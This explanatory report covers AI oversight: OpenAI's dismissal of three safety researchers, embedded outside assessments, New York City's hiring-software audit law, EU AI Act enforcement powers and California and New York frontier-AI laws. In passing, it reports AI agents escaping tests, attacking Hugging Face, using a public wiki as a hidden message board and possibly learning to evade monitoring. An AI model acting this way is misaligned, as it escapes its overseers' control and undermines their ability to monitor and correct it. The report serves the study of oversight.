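In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In statements quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said a manager had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. He said he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

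Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, and denied it. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They said they feared the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

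OpenAI gave a different account. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) cites a post on X in which the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the three researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond this but did not publicly explain what else they had done.

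The public evidence does not show who is right. A company that gives outsiders access to its secrets needs rules about what staff may share, and a serious leak could justify dismissal. But OpenAI has not described the leak publicly, and the researchers say the company did not describe it to them either, so other employees cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired.

That uncertainty could damage future investigations even if all three dismissals were justified. The Hugging Face investigators relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled its data and to find more of it. Whistleblower laws protect some reports of danger, but an evaluator mostly needs ordinary help, such as an engineer mentioning that another set of logs exists. A cautious employee can choose not to mention the logs, and the evaluator may never find out.

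### Four embedded assessors

The incident strengthened the case for putting outsiders inside AI companies before anything goes wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. METR gave another reason in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, warning that future models might learn to avoid detection and that nobody could check this without deep access to internal systems. METR did find it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported misbehaviour by its models, but OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents, which makes even that reassurance look doubtful.

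Sam Altman promised access like an employee's on 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessments. One was that companies should have time to fix problems before assessors disclose them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay makes sense if a finding would help attackers, but it also gives a company time to prepare its public response.

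The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* were more limited than Altman's promise. METR will examine reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for the behaviour its developers want.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
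| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training | Six weeks, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

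Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Zvi Mowshowitz compares it to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will learn less from it than from the other assessments.

Apollo Research can publish its conclusions even when they are unfavourable, and can explain how redactions affected them. It greatly values its right to describe the limits of its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". But if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The restriction protects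 OpenAI against rumours, but also lets it keep an accurate account out of the report when the only evidence is what someone said.

Assessors also have limited access to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides' remarks. Slack messages would have been especially useful for studying the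 Hugging Face incident, in which staff noticed warning signs weeks before the attack and misjudged them.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, described its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the people it sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Many earlier arrangements did not guarantee a public record of refusals.

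However, Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its terms are stricter in this respect than those of the Hugging Face investigation, which was mostly about such a model. If Transluce found in January that an unreleased model was likely to attack another company, it could not tell the public.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the investigation's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to it. This would give the committee a regular source of information that does not pass through the company's executives, which it has lacked. But Transluce has no outside authority to turn to if the committee does nothing.

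Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. Balesni's account suggests that OpenAI's staff expected this gap. In the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why this was necessary, since Altman had already promised the auditors access like an employee's.

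## New York City's required audits of hiring software

OpenAI's assessors had to negotiate their access because no law entitled them to it. New York City, by contrast, has legally required independent audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 was the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024). The city's experience shows that such a requirement can achieve little when the enforcing agency cannot tell who has broken it.

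The law applies to hiring and promotion for jobs based in the city. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. A program that ranks applicants and automatically rejects the bottom half would qualify, but one that only schedules interviews would not.

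An employer that uses such a tool must have had an independent auditor check it within the past year. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The penalty for a violation is $500 to $1,500 a day. Most employers lease the software from a vendor, but the law makes the employer responsible because vendors are often based outside the city's jurisdiction.

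### What the audit measures

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interview, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

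US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The tool in the example has a ratio of 0.75, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Under city guidance, employers need not act on an audit's results, as The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out. The employer could publish the ratio and keep using the tool. The audit also leaves out age and disability, so a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could get a perfect score.

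Missing data can make the ratio much less informative. Suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 30 of 120 women, and the ratio would be about 0.63. If it had selected all 20, the ratio would be about 1.04. The published figure of 0.75 could therefore come from a tool that strongly favours men or one that slightly favours women.

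Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, applied this method to real audits. In 83% of the 116 audits they collected, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Where they could calculate a range, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, since it puts all the applicants with missing data in one group. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest.

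### When an employer publishes nothing

The employer decides whether the law covers its tool. Two employers can lease the same software, but only one will need an audit if the other gives the scores less weight. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the predominant role in decisions. Outsiders cannot see how much weight a manager gave a score.

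*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the city's draft rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers could use it to exempt themselves. Companies wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it.

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 trained Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students checked 391 employers, most of which had hired recent Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships.

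| | Employers checked | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. But the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers already known to have posted audits, so the 5% they found may be too high for similar employers in general.

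These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Nobody can tell whether a missing audit is a breach without knowing whether the law covers the employer, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." They list several possible explanations for a missing audit, with different legal consequences.

| Why nobody can find an employer's audit | Is the employer breaking the law? |
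|---|---|
| It does not use such a tool | No |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It uses a covered tool but has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It uses a covered tool and is still looking for an auditor | Yes |
| It uses a covered tool and is keeping an unfavourable audit private | Yes |
| It posted the audit in an obscure part of its website | Probably, because the law requires clear and conspicuous posting |

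The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

Some employers probably hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. A lawyer might well advise withholding the audit, because a discrimination lawsuit that used it as evidence could cost much more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

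Employers do publish some bad results, however. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues later collected included at least one ratio below 0.8. Publishing such a figure remains risky. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases about unintentional discrimination, but New York State explicitly banned such discrimination in its human rights law that December. A bad audit could therefore have a consequence under state law that it does not have under Local Law 144, which gives employers another reason to keep one private.

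Wright and colleagues would require an audit of any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the score. They would also have employers file their audits in one public collection. The city could go further and require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no software requiring one. An employer that filed nothing would then clearly be breaking the law. A law on frontier models would have the same gap as Local Law 144 if each company could decide for itself whether a model was dangerous enough to need an audit.

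### What auditors had to work with

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists between July 2023 and January 2024. The auditors' main practical difficulty was getting data. The law puts duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records. Some vendors resisted sharing them or had confidentiality agreements with their clients. One auditor described the vendor as an adversary and said the team had to be "kind of aggressive" to get what it needed.

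Some clients had little useful data to give. One had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because about half of the US population is. The city's rules prohibit guessing applicants' backgrounds, but auditors said people still did it, often from names.

The rules also leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of a client's data that would produce excellent results.

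Employers may pool their data with that of other companies using the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in a published audit came from the employer that posted it. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools sold by the vendor HireVue appeared to share some of the same underlying results. The rules allow artificial test data when there is too little real data, and in some audits the applicants' scores were random numbers, which cannot show how a tool treats real people.

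The auditors also disagreed about what made them independent. The law bars an auditor with a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but the employer still pays for the audit, and Wright and colleagues point to false reporting by third-party auditors of air pollution. Some interviewees thought they could advise a client on reducing bias and remain independent, while others thought an auditor should only assess. Two of them pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some early audits were done inside the employer's organisation, on the argument that a different department counted as independent.

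Two interviewees said that broader consulting paid better than audits, which might be one-time or annual. An auditor who hopes to sell consulting has a reason to keep the client happy. A strict ban on consulting for audit clients would remove this incentive, but one auditor said that working closely with clients had improved the clients' data and made a better audit possible.

### The "first pancake"

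Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but did not think it worked well. One defended it as a "first pancake", which usually comes out badly but makes the later ones better. Another said the audits had given clients a single document describing their AI system and a language for discussing it.

Wright and colleagues make a similar defence of the law despite their findings. They think it is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. The employer that stopped using its tools in New York is some evidence of this, although nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software were any fairer.

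The law did lead to audits. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 11 organisations conducting them and 44 reports, some of which contained several audits. But the reports came from only 31 employers and vendors, which included about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research organisation where Groves works, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of outside auditing that made hiring fairer.

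Future laws could preserve more of what auditors learn. Gerchick's team of six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the audits because the city kept no central collection. Some organisations posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results. The team found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them to a report from 2024, even though the law requires a yearly audit for any tool still in use.

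### How the city looked for breaches

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published an audit of DCWP's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective".

DCWP relied mainly on complaints. It also reviewed 32 companies whose audits had already been found by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and identified one breach. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether the employer had posted the results properly, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits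 and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper reports the same figures. One company can commit several breaches, so the 17 potential breaches may involve fewer than 17 companies.

The choice of companies to review was a bigger weakness than the missed breaches. All 32 had published an audit, so even a perfect review would not have found an employer that used a covered tool without publishing one.

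Complaints were unlikely to alert DCWP to many violations. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's public information and complaints line, and 75% never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a shortage of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most test calls didn't reach the agency and applicants rarely know whether the law covers the software assessing them.

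Wright and colleagues had attributed part of the problem to the law, which they said gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law does allow such investigations but that DCWP rarely conducted them. If the Comptroller is right, DCWP could have collected more evidence than it did. It also made little use of its own investigation procedures or the technical experts in another city office.

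DCWP's limited resources explain some of this. DCWP testified that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that when the law passed. Like the federal office that inspects research ethics boards, it had broad responsibilities and too few people to check much of what they covered.

### Since the Comptroller's audit

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to direct complaints properly, consult the city's technical experts, check that employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software in its investigations. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding breaches without them. It also would not fully investigate the 17 potential breaches, though it said it might review some.

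The department has since become more active under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In autumn 2026, three city agencies issued a joint policy statement on AI enforcement, according to The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

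These changes address the shortage of expertise, but the employer still decides whether the law covers its tool. WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the rules on algorithms that DCWP enforces, but gives no example of a case brought under it.

DCWP's largest recent case, which concerned delivery workers' pay, suggests one way to get better evidence. In September 2026, DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million to settle claims that it had underpaid workers or paid them late. It must also set up a system through which workers can send information about their trips directly to DCWP, so the department will not have to rely on the company's account. Job applicants could similarly report which employers had used software to assess them, but not how much weight an employer gave to a score, so DCWP would still need to question the employer and examine its records.

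## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, has far stronger powers over the makers of the most capable AI models than New York City has over employers that skip a required audit, which face only modest fines. Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, the Commission can demand a company's evidence, test a model itself and order the company to withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California and New York State have imposed some similar duties on AI developers, but with much smaller fines.

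These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes that year as a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

### Duties on the most capable models

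Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Companies have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the dangers include chemical and biological attacks, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. The Act as adopted presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk because of its abilities, number of users or access to tools.

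Article 55 gives the makers of these models four duties. They must evaluate their models, partly by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks from developing the models. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the models and the machines that hold them against attackers.

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides more detail. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must do so another way.

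### The safety framework and the model report

Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the code's safety chapter. This chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for each company to write a safety framework that divides every systemic risk into measurable tiers, mostly defined by what a model can do. The company must say which tiers it considers acceptable and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It must also name the points during development, starting well before release, at which it will run tests. The AI Office receives the framework without redactions, but the company defines the tiers itself.

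The company then applies the framework to a particular model and sends the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model in the EU. If it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim report and finish the full one within 15 business days. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. METR relied on the limited abilities of Anthropic's model when it agreed with the company's "low" rating. A company that made the same argument in its report would have to say when it would no longer hold.

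The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples give a company less room to mislead than samples it picks itself, though five are far too few to reveal rare behaviour. The public sees much less, because companies need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce a systemic risk. They can also leave out sensitive material.

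Signatories also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. Both periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that is slow to recognise its own agents, as OpenAI was after the Hugging Face attack, therefore has longer to report.

### When a company can skip outside evaluation

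Signatories to the code must have both their own staff and independent external evaluators test a model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions. A company can skip the external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the code's process, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Suppose a company releases a cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. The company can claim the first exception for a given risk if the new version scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and the company has found no new way for it to cause that harm. Any known differences between the two models, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, must also be unlikely to increase the risk. This avoids much repetitive testing, but it relies on quick benchmarks and on differences the company knows about. A change in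 training could make a model more deceptive without changing its benchmark scores and without the company knowing.

To use the second exception, a company must have started looking for evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few evaluators are qualified, so companies could rely on this exception often. A company that uses either exception must justify it in the model report. The AI Office should therefore at least receive an explanation it can challenge, whereas New York's enforcers could not tell why an employer had posted no audit.

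The evaluators must have enough time, computing power and engineering help, as well as suitable access to the model. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks. If the test requires it, access can include the model's internals, its unedited reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The company chooses the evaluators but must justify the choice in its report.

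After release, companies must also give some outside researchers free access to the model. The companies promise not to sue these researchers or cut off their access for what they test or publish. The researchers must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This guarantee is better than many evaluators have negotiated for themselves, but it covers only models on the market, so it would not have helped Transluce publish findings about a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

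### Who signed

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far.

Meta refused to sign the code of practice in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but it must find its own way to show the AI Office that it does.

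### From a request to a fine

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office's powers as a series of increasingly severe steps. Four articles of the AI Act contain the main powers, and Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, explains what each means in practice.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
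| 91 | Demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance | It must state its purpose and set a deadline |
| 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The documents were insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk; it must first consult a board of member states |
| 93 | Order the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | An order to reduce a risk needs serious concerns arising from an evaluation |
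| 101 | Fine the company | The breach was intentional or negligent, and the company has had a chance to respond |

Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion has told the AI Office that its public model cannot break into a well-defended network without human help. A Dutch hosting firm then traces an intrusion to that model. The AI Office asks the company for the test logs behind its claim and a list of similar incidents. The company sends a summary that leaves out the worrying runs.

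Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company just for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. California, by contrast, has had to take its complaint about OpenAI's answers to court.

The AI Office next decides to test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it first discuss the company's internal tests and safeguards with the company, then request access through the model's ordinary interface or by other means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets testers ask for the model's weights, the machines it runs on and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers are trying. It can also require the kind of access that Anthropic voluntarily gave METR, which was close to an employee's, and can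 fine a company that refuses.

The Commission also chooses any outside experts. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the company or any other AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to the Commission's choice. These rules address much of the criticism of METR's independence, but they could make it awkward to appoint METR or Apollo Research, which know the companies' systems best.

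In the example, the experts find that the model can break into the network unaided. The Commission would usually discuss remedies with the company and could make the company's promises binding. If the company offered too little, the Commission could order it to add safeguards or take the model off the EU market. In an emergency, the Commission can temporarily block a model based on an initial finding, before opening formal proceedings.

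To impose a fine for the original breach, the Commission must open proceedings and send the company its preliminary findings. The company can see the evidence against it and has at least 21 days to reply. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million. The company can challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission generally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

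The Commission must protect business secrets. But if it disagrees with a company's claim that information is confidential, or finds a stronger public interest in disclosure, it can publish the information after giving notice, even if the company objects. Neither METR nor the Hugging Face investigators could overrule a redaction.

### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training content or joined informal talks with the office.

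Incidents soon took up more of the AI Office's attention. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report. The Commission would not say when the report was filed. Cornelißen notes that the date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models.

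By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had waited a long time for access to Anthropic's model. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on companies' results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

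OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

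Virkkunen admitted that the Commission did not have the full picture. Companies had filed incident reports, but she said they sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. Companies cannot report incidents they have missed, even when reporting is mandatory.

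The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. When Stanciuc (2026) described the case in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings or fined either company under the Act.

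During the year, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not postpone enforcement against the makers of general-purpose models.

### Whether the Act covers a test

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers therefore doubt whether the Act applies.

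A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules to the testing phase, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, a badly contained test would be exempt unless the agents got out, so the Commission could punish an escape but would have little say over the precautions that might have prevented it.

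Bloomberg's sources suggested a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this because it mentions risks from a model's development. If the argument succeeds, the Commission could ask what the company knew about its containment before the test began, which is a more useful question. But the company could reply that Article 55 does not yet apply to a model it has never put on the market.

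The Hugging Face attack falls on both sides of that line, because it involved both an unreleased research model and the public GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission could probably make its case more easily for the public model, although the unreleased model carried out most of the attack.

Internal deployment raises a similar problem. The Act's preamble says the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company that kept a powerful model in-house to speed up its own research could try to rely on that passage. The code's signatories have promised to assess risks throughout a model's development, but the code is voluntary, and the Commission has not yet tested how far it can hold a company to that promise before the company releases the model.

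### The companies' objections

Google signed the code but shared some of Meta's concerns. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned in July 2025 that requirements that slow approvals or expose trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. A full report and a month of outside testing for each model would be a significant burden for a company that releases several models a year.

The code's exceptions partly address this objection, because a minor update does not need a full outside evaluation. The safety chapter also applies to only a few companies, which are among those best able to afford compliance. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its operator could prove compliance might hurt more than a fine.

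The Commission and its experts have a legal duty to keep business secrets, but that duty would not prevent theft. Attackers have already stolen a key from METR, and a government office with access to several companies' most capable models would be a much more attractive target. Testers could reduce this risk by working on the company's own machines, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, instead of taking copies of the model weights.

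The Commission also faces political pressure. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States. Most of the relevant models are American, so the Commission can hardly enforce these duties without affecting American firms.

### Loopholes and capacity

Critics who want stricter enforcement worry most about companies' role in producing the evidence. In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to be ready to move from information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

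The Commission has started to build that capacity. In June it appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can vote by simple majority to alert the Commission to a dangerous model, which can lead to an information request or an evaluation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. But most of the panel's members have other jobs in universities and research organisations, and reading millions of agent transcripts would need a permanent staff with a lot of computing power.

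The AI Office's on-site powers also vary by type of investigation. Mondaq says the office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. Mondaq does not list the same powers for investigations of the model itself. The access rules partly make up for this, because testers can work with the model much as an employee would. But testers would still struggle to learn why staff ignored a warning, one of the main questions after the Hugging Face attack.

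The AI Office could also learn about problems from complaints, but its public complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that businesses that build products on a model can complain about its maker through a separate channel. A company that an AI agent has attacked may not be one of those businesses. In that case, it could still contact the AI Office but would not have the same formal right to complain.

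People who work for or with a model's maker can use a separate whistleblower tool. They can send reports through a secure inbox in any EU language and stay anonymous, even when answering follow-up questions. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over what staff could tell outsiders, some engineers may prefer that inbox to talking to an evaluator.

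## State laws in California and New York

California and New York let each AI company write its own safety rules, but require it to publish them and can fine it for breaking them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law gives state officials the European Commission's powers to test a model or take it off the market.

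### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Outsiders cannot always tell which companies count as frontier developers or large frontier developers under SB 53, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and listed only OpenAI as large. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and it must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify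 who meets them.

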